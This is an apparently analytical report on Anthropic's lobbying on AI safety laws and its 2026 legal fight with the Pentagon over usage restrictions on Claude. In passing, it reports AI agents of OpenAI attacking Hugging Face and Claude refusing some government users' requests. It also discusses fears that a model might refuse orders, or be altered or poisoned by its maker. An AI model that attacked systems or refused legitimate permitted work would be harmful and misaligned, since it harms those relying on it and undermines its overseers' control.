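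Anthropic's requests are poor evidence that it wanted a barrier to entry. It asked legislators to remove detailed state guidance and enforcement before any harm, which are the parts of a safety law most likely to keep out newcomers. But the same changes lightened its own duties, and they probably made the bill worse at preventing catastrophes, because liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, or 4 percent of the expected damage. Economists commonly give this as a reason to regulate the most dangerous activities in advance. Anthropic said it preferred deterrence because the field was too young for fixed rules, an argument that was respectable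 in 2024 but also suited the company.

### From SB 53 to the June 2026 framework

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of its motives than either side has suggested, because the company already followed the practices the law would require, as it acknowledged in its endorsement. Anthropic did lose goodwill in Washington for supporting the bill, and Sacks attacked the company a month later. But SB 53 was not a tough law by the time it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

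Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. After the state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Clark said that some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a developer might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan. Some safety advocates accused him of misrepresenting the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it when she signed it in December. On all three state bills, Anthropic became more supportive as the duties became lighter. OpenAI did the same in New York, though it was less supportive to begin with.

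Anthropic made a much more demanding request on 10 June 2026, when it told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The Decoder reports that the federal framework Anthropic proposed in place of state laws would require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months, they would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic expected companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, so it proposed that someone rate the evaluators and assign them to developers.

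These duties went beyond any American law then in force, and a company that wanted only an easy certificate of good behaviour would probably not have suggested the assignment system. However, Constantin thought Anthropic had timed its proposal deliberately. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, while Congress was negotiating a deal to preempt state AI laws in exchange for online safety rules. These circumstances gave Anthropic reasons to look responsible and to put forward its own proposal early.

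### The draft bill of October 2026

On Friday 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company had been showing privately to lawmakers. The leak let outsiders compare what Anthropic asked for in public with what it asked for in private, which people who study lobbying can rarely do.

The largest difference was that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and dropped the system for rating and assigning them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price", Hashim reports. Anthropic had identified this danger itself four months earlier. The Commerce Department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators later, or to define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. In June Amodei, in *Policy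 on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. It is hard to see why someone who thinks they are that slow would leave every future improvement to Congress.

The draft also made a dangerous model difficult to stop. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that no other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

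The draft's preemption of state law caused as much anger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The overridden laws would have included SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, along with the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The rival FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Hashim found that Anthropic's version went further because it also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Preemption had already divided safety advocates that summer. In July Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best safety framework yet, but judged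 it worse than nothing as written because it overrode so much state law.

Anthropic's draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. This was less unusual than the outrage suggested. Anthropic took the definition from California's SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills generally set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. However, SB 53 uses the threshold to identify the risks that a developer must plan for and assess, so setting it high means that some paperwork goes undone. Anthropic's draft uses it to limit when the government may stop a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. The attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei had given in September as a main reason to slow down, did little damage. To suspend a model that had behaved that way, Commerce would have to persuade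 a judge that something vastly worse was about to happen.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the post at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company hoped to see passed. He defended the court's role on the grounds that officials could abuse a power to halt models, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He conceded most on preemption, saying that Anthropic would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also thought it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

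Cimino also said that the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, but this is in tension with a clause forbidding every other agency to suspend a model. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and wrote that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. In his reading, Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

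That reading fits the draft better than Sacks's theory of a barrier to entry. Evaluators who certify themselves would cost a start-up little too, and a court test that makes models hard to block protects every developer, including Anthropic's rivals. The draft mostly looks like the work of a company that the government had recently hurt. It is reasonable to want a judge between oneself and a hostile administration, and the public may benefit from that check too. But fear of officials does not explain why the draft dropped the assignment of evaluators, which would have restrained developers without giving officials any power to stop a model. The drafters may have meant to add it later, a possibility that Cimino's remark about omissions allows. If they did not, this is the clearest case in the record of Anthropic asking for less in private than in public.

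The retreat came after the leak, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November sequel to his September essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests, audits and speed limits, which is much more than the draft contained. A revised bill would show how much of that Anthropic is willing to put into legal language.

### Chip exports

Anthropic has supported limits on selling advanced AI chips to China longer and more loudly than it has supported any safety law. In April 2025 it asked the Commerce Department to tighten Biden's planned export rule and pay for better enforcement, and claimed that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American firms should compete instead of telling "tall tales". Nvidia supplies many of the chips on which Claude runs, and that November it agreed to invest up to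 $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling the chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The administration had by then decided to allow some of those sales, so he risked offending both the White House and a supplier that had agreed to invest in his company.

People often cite Anthropic's support for export controls as the best proof that it acts on principle, and this support does show that the company would make sacrifices for its position. But export controls also fit Salop and Scheffman's theory better than SB 53 does. They raise costs for Chinese laboratories, whose open-weight models are the main cheap alternative to Claude, and hardly raise Anthropic's own. They may also leave more chips for American buyers. Amodei has consistently argued that an authoritarian government should not get powerful AI first, and he would presumably believe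 this even if Anthropic sold nothing. Because both this belief and Anthropic's commercial interest favor export controls, its lobbying for them doesn't show which one motivates the company.

### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI has changed its position more than Anthropic has. In May 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency, the most restrictive proposal that any large American developer had made. Yet documents that Time obtained the following month showed that in 2022 OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought stricter duties. The two positions are compatible, since Altman's licence was for much more powerful systems, but OpenAI was still asking for strict rules on future models while resisting them for a model it already sold.

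In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state laws if they cooperated with the federal government. This would have replaced legal duties with voluntary commitments, whereas Anthropic wanted a federal standard before it would accept preemption of state laws. That spring Altman said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", which completed OpenAI's reversal on regulation. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

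These changes follow political power rather closely. OpenAI wanted licensing when the Biden administration was considering strong rules, and freedom from state laws when the Trump administration was removing rules, as one would expect of a company seeking favour. The move back towards restraint is harder to explain as favour-seeking, because Trump had just called the danger a hoax. It came two months after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Such an attack should change a sincere person's mind, but it might also worry a company's lawyers.

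Illinois offered a more direct comparison in the spring of 2026, when the two companies backed different bills in the same legislature. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which experts described to Fortune (2026) as a markedly weak approach to liability for catastrophes. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report catastrophic risks. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3261 was plainly the stricter bill, but it could both protect children better and hurt a competitor. It would cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and does not allow anyone under 18 to use its own Claude apps, while ChatGPT is open to teenagers.

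### Money and access

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. OpenAI's reported total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, nearly nine times as much as either. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, and the filings list subjects but not which side a company took or how much it spent on each bill. They also exclude lobbying in the states, where most of the fights over safety laws have taken place, and election spending, which companies and their backers report separately.

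The totals give little support to the idea that Anthropic bought its influence. In 2024, when it won changes to SB 1047, it spent about 3 percent as much as Meta on federal lobbying. Its spending rose sharply in 2025, but it could have been promoting regulation for profit, promoting it from conviction, or responding to having made enemies in the White House.

Companies often influence policy in ways that lobbying filings don't record. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic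 research, and nine mentioned its control of information that policymakers need. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are nearly the opposite of the harm that Sacks alleges.

The interviews record what informed people believed before SB 53 and Trump's return to office. Seventeen people are too few to represent everyone in the field, and a channel that fifteen of them mention may still have little effect. The study cannot show that a company caused any particular law to change, but it suggests where to look for influence. The October draft fits one of its channels well. According to Cimino, lawmakers wanted legislative text and Anthropic supplied it. An office without its own experts may start from a company's draft simply because it is available, even if nobody in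 the office is corrupt.

Later work has found similar patterns of access. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had held separate workshops for the companies that make the models and had given civil society groups fewer chances to take part. Both groups oppose the industry's influence, and their report has stronger evidence of who had access than of what the access achieved. Birhane and colleagues extend the charge of regulatory capture to the whole AI industry, which makes it harder to tell one company's lobbying from another's. Nobody has yet traced a series of amendments to AI bills back to the companies that requested them and assessed whether the changes harmed the public, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

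### Critics on the left and among safety advocates

A month before the October draft leaked, Noah had warned from the left against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the draft illustrated the risk well. In the draft's defense, developers know more about their models than any legislator, and Congress can hardly write a useful law without asking them. But Congress can ask a company for information without starting from its bill, and it could have started from the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House.

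On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories wanted AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have all had the same complaint.

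Anthropic has answered this kind of criticism since its early years by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. If so, pausing alone would achieve little, and a company can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone while racing until one exists. But a company with no concern for safety could give the same answer and behave the same way. A promise to stop alone if necessary was one of the few things that would have distinguished a sincere company from an insincere one, because only a company that meant it would want to be bound by it. Withdrawing the promise made Anthropic's sincerity harder to verify, whatever its reasons.

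### Why motive does not settle whether a rule is good

Even if someone proved Anthropic's motives beyond doubt, legislators would still have to decide whether a model should need an outside evaluation and who should choose the evaluator. In much of the argument about Anthropic, people accept or reject a claim because of where it came from instead of the reasons for it, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

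The chemical company DuPont shows how a selfish motive can help produce a good rule. It made a large share of the world's CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and for years it resisted regulation. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Sincere motives can also lead to a bad rule. Many of the Americans who campaigned for Prohibition sincerely wanted to protect families from drunkenness, but the ban enriched bootleggers until the country repealed it in 1933.

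Motive matters more when legislators have to take a company's word. A developer may be the only one who knows what its unreleased models can do or how much a safety test costs, and a company that gains from a particular answer deserves less trust when nobody can check it. Motive also helps to predict how a company will behave once a law is in force, such as whether it will look for the most lenient evaluator. Legislators can guard against both problems without knowing a company's motives, by giving the government its own technical staff to check what developers report and by having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator. Anthropic proposed the second measure in June 2026 and left it out in October.

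## Did the government punish Anthropic for what it said?

On 27 February 2026, four months after Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company sued, alleging First Amendment retaliation, meaning that the government had punished it for speech the Constitution protects. By the end of September two federal courts had ruled on that claim, one finding that the government had retaliated and the other that it had not.

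The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judges grant summary judgment when the two sides do not really disagree about the facts that matter, so the government did not contest most of the events below.

### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could, for instance, use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military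 asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

For two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the $200 million agreement. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

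The demand applied to every AI supplier, because on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. WFMD reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department sought neither of the uses Anthropic feared, mass surveillance and weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who should decide how the AI could be used. The department refused to let a supplier forbid something the law allowed, while Anthropic considered the laws too out of date to rely on.

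Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, by then Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to let the department use Claude for any lawful purpose. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security systems, and cut it off from the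 department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

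Trump announced his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase out its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to seize a veto over military operations. He told his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have barred a truck maker that supplied the military from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

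Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, which was the only analysis the government produced to justify its actions. On Tuesday Hegseth signed the formal determination. It relied on a statute known as Section 3252, which covers equipment for the military's national security systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge a decision under the 2018 Act only in a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March.

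### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin provisionally blocked all three actions on 26 March. In her order, reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, she described the disagreement over surveillance and weapons as an important public debate but left it for others to settle. The August ruling concerned only whether the government's response had broken the law.

In the western states, a company that alleges retaliation has to prove that it engaged in speech or other activity the Constitution protects, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the response. If the company proves all this, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

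The government said the case involved only a bargaining position, not speech, but Lin disagreed. The Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and in 2024 it rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. Amodei had been discussing how far a government should use AI against its own citizens, which is not just a private commercial matter. The government did not contest that its actions would discourage others from speaking, and Lin found ample evidence that they would.

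Lin relied heavily on Michael's memorandum for evidence of motive. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic used the talks for its own public relations and began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is unusually direct evidence, because officials seldom write down that criticism influenced a decision. Lin also cited the attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in the two posts, the timing, and the decision to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had made the findings the law requires. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

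Some of this evidence is less clear than Lin made it sound. She wrote that the memorandum based the risk "principally" on Anthropic's public relations and hostility in the press. But the press was only one of four reasons Michael gave. The others were Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed demand for an approval role in operations, and its questions about how the military had used Claude. Lin also read Trump's complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a reference to public pressure, but in the same sentence Trump complained about the company's terms of service. Still, the test does not require speech to be the main motive, and one reason out of four can be substantial.

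### The defence that failed

The government argued that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin's best answer was that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a risk. The first mention of a supply chain designation came in late February, after newspapers had reported the dispute.

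The government had also acted as if it did not believe its own finding. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. An official would hardly want to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software, though he might reasonably consider a product both essential and risky, since dependence on an untrustworthy supplier is a common worry. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

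The government drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks, arguing that officials angry about Anthropic's speech would have ended them. Lin thought the government was publicly punishing Anthropic for its criticism while negotiating privately, in talks that might still succeed. That fits the evidence, but so does a simpler explanation, that Hegseth used the designation to get better terms.

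Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. The government had said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. But on 24 February Hegseth had made the punishment depend on whether Anthropic accepted them.

The government also asked for the more lenient standard that courts apply when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under that standard, an agency may sometimes drop a contractor over speech that disrupts the agency's work, if the agency's interest outweighs the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that the standard did not apply, because an order covering every agency and every military supplier's private dealings is an exercise of sovereign power, not a purchasing decision. She added that the government would have lost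 under it anyway. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

### Due process, the statute and the claims Anthropic lost

Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment. The government must normally give notice and a chance to object before it takes away a legal right, unless the matter is urgent. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement, but it does when combined with the loss of a right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The company estimated that this would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

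Notice would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. Any AI supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models, so distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left to single it out.

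Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks, which does not cover a company openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he said only that none were available. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, although they had earlier refused to agree to an injunction against it.

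Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin held that accusing a president of exceeding a statute does not automatically raise a constitutional question, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. Anthropic also lost part of its claim that individual agencies had issued unlawful orders, because five of them, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve's board, had done nothing and won on every claim. The rest of the judgment favored Anthropic, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the department may still end its contracts by lawful means.

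### The government's case in the D.C. Circuit

Lin and the government agreed that the military may choose its own suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, objected that she had not applied this principle fully enough. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," but argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also wrote the only outside brief for the government in Anthropic's other case, where 15 briefs supported the company.

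The argument about trust is better than it appears in Michael's memorandum. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model the way a buyer can take apart a truck, so the model's buyer has to rely more on the maker's good faith. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow principles that the company wrote. A commander might sensibly worry that a model trained this way will refuse an order at a bad moment, even if its maker never intends sabotage. This worry does not depend on anything Amodei told a newspaper, so it would give the government a motive unrelated to speech.

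On 8 April three judges of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on. In the part of the order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. The order did not decide the case, which the judges agreed to hear quickly. MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, while Lin's injunction kept it available to civilian agencies.

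The judges had divided by the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". On 25 September Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

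Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was risky. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a continuing overseas operation. On due process, he held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 Act lets an agency postpone notice when national security is urgent, though the need does not seem very urgent when the order kept Claude in use for up to six months.

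Lin had looked at two such incidents and considered them much less serious. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the incident over a military operation, an Anthropic executive had only asked a software vendor a question. Anthropic took no action, and before 27 February Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude. These facts do not suggest that Anthropic would commit sabotage, but they offer somewhat more support for the milder claim that the Pentagon could not be sure what Claude or Anthropic would do.

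The milder claim was enough for Katsas because the 2018 Act refers to "any person" where the older Section 3252 has "an adversary", and it covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, which does not require bad intent, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson thought Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes both opinions, warns that an ordinary licence term could now get a contractor excluded. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, took Anthropic's side in court, but the concern is well founded. Most software comes with conditions on its use, and under the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat a supplier's open insistence on one as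 a security risk.

### How two courts disagreed about speech

Because the two statutes differ, both courts could be right about what a supply chain risk is. Their findings on the First Amendment are much harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning at length. Katsas accepted that the Constitution "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion had seriously harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion.

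Katsas based his argument on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. After Amodei published the essay on the abuse of AI in January 2026, the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted against the company only after he rejected its terms. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's insults as a poor guide to whether an official act is lawful, and pointed out that Hegseth had also complained at length in the same post about the company's refusal to give unrestricted access.

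This is persuasive against the idea that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions in general, but less so against Lin's finding that it punished the company for publicly criticising the government during the dispute. Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the contract term and criticised the demand. The punishment came a day later, but that timing cannot show which of the two provoked it.

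The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Anthropic only had to persuade Lin that speech was a substantial motive, and then the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Katsas described a test under which Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. That difference may decide a case when the evidence is mixed. The courts also judged different conduct. Lin reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which look much more like punishment than a Pentagon decision about its own purchases does.

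### The appeals and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's article appeared. The designation under the 2018 Act stands until the court acts.

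In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment set aside the other designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and she ruled that agencies could not lawfully carry out Trump's ban. Under the two decisions, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the government may not cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies or from those contractors' other business.

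The Pentagon moved to drop Claude more slowly than Hegseth's post implied. On 5 March its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing its products. But the government's lawyers told Lin during the summary judgment proceedings that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and she attributed this to her injunction.

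### Was support for regulation a cause?

Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic for supporting AI laws. Katsas expressly ruled that it had not. Lin's finding concerned what Amodei said about the military's use of Claude. She did not decide a separate claim under the Petition Clause, the part of the First Amendment that protects the right to lobby the government.

The events of 2025 also count against the explanation that the government punished Anthropic for what it said. The Pentagon signed its July agreement with Anthropic only weeks after the company had lobbied against the moratorium on state AI laws, and it was discussing a larger role for Claude in the same autumn that Anthropic endorsed SB 53. When Hegseth later threatened the company, he demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" as a contract term, not that it stop lobbying. If it had agreed, it could presumably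 have kept supporting whatever bills it liked.

Some evidence does suggest that the government punished Anthropic for its views. Hegseth's sneer at "effective altruism" and Trump's "RADICAL LEFT" echo complaints that Sacks and his allies had made about the company since the previous summer. On 27 February Amodei told his staff in a memo that soon leaked that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. He had dealt with these officials for months, but he was an angry party to the dispute, and his belief is not evidence of what Hegseth thought. Hostility to a company's politics gives an official a motive to punish it, but the motive alone is weak evidence that he did.

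Political hostility might better explain how severe the punishment was. Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it gave the Federal Housing Finance Agency no reason to stop and did not justify forbidding a military supplier to use Claude in its civilian business. Lin thought that the government went this far to deter other critics. Officials may also have been more willing to go this far because they already disliked Anthropic's politics, including its views on regulation. The evidence from the two cases is not enough to tell these explanations apart. A useful comparison would be a company that quietly refused the same terms and had never lobbied for a safety law, but Hegseth told Amodei that no other vendor had raised these concerns.

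According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic said the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, such a contractor will still have a right to call for regulation, but it will have trouble proving retaliation if it has also refused a contract term, because officials can cite the refusal as their reason. A company with strong views on AI safety is more likely than most to refuse a contract term.

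## Are investigations and release restrictions ordinary oversight or political pressure?

The February orders against Anthropic followed a contract dispute. Two later federal actions began with a more common reason for oversight, the risk that AI models could help hackers or break into computers on their own. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two new Anthropic models, and on 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Both actions also gave the administration more power over companies whose calls for regulation its officials had attacked.

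### How a hands-off administration came to control models

In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind Biden's export rule for advanced AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But a year later, senior officials spent days in round-the-clock alarm after Anthropic showed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of users, according to unnamed insiders cited in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026).

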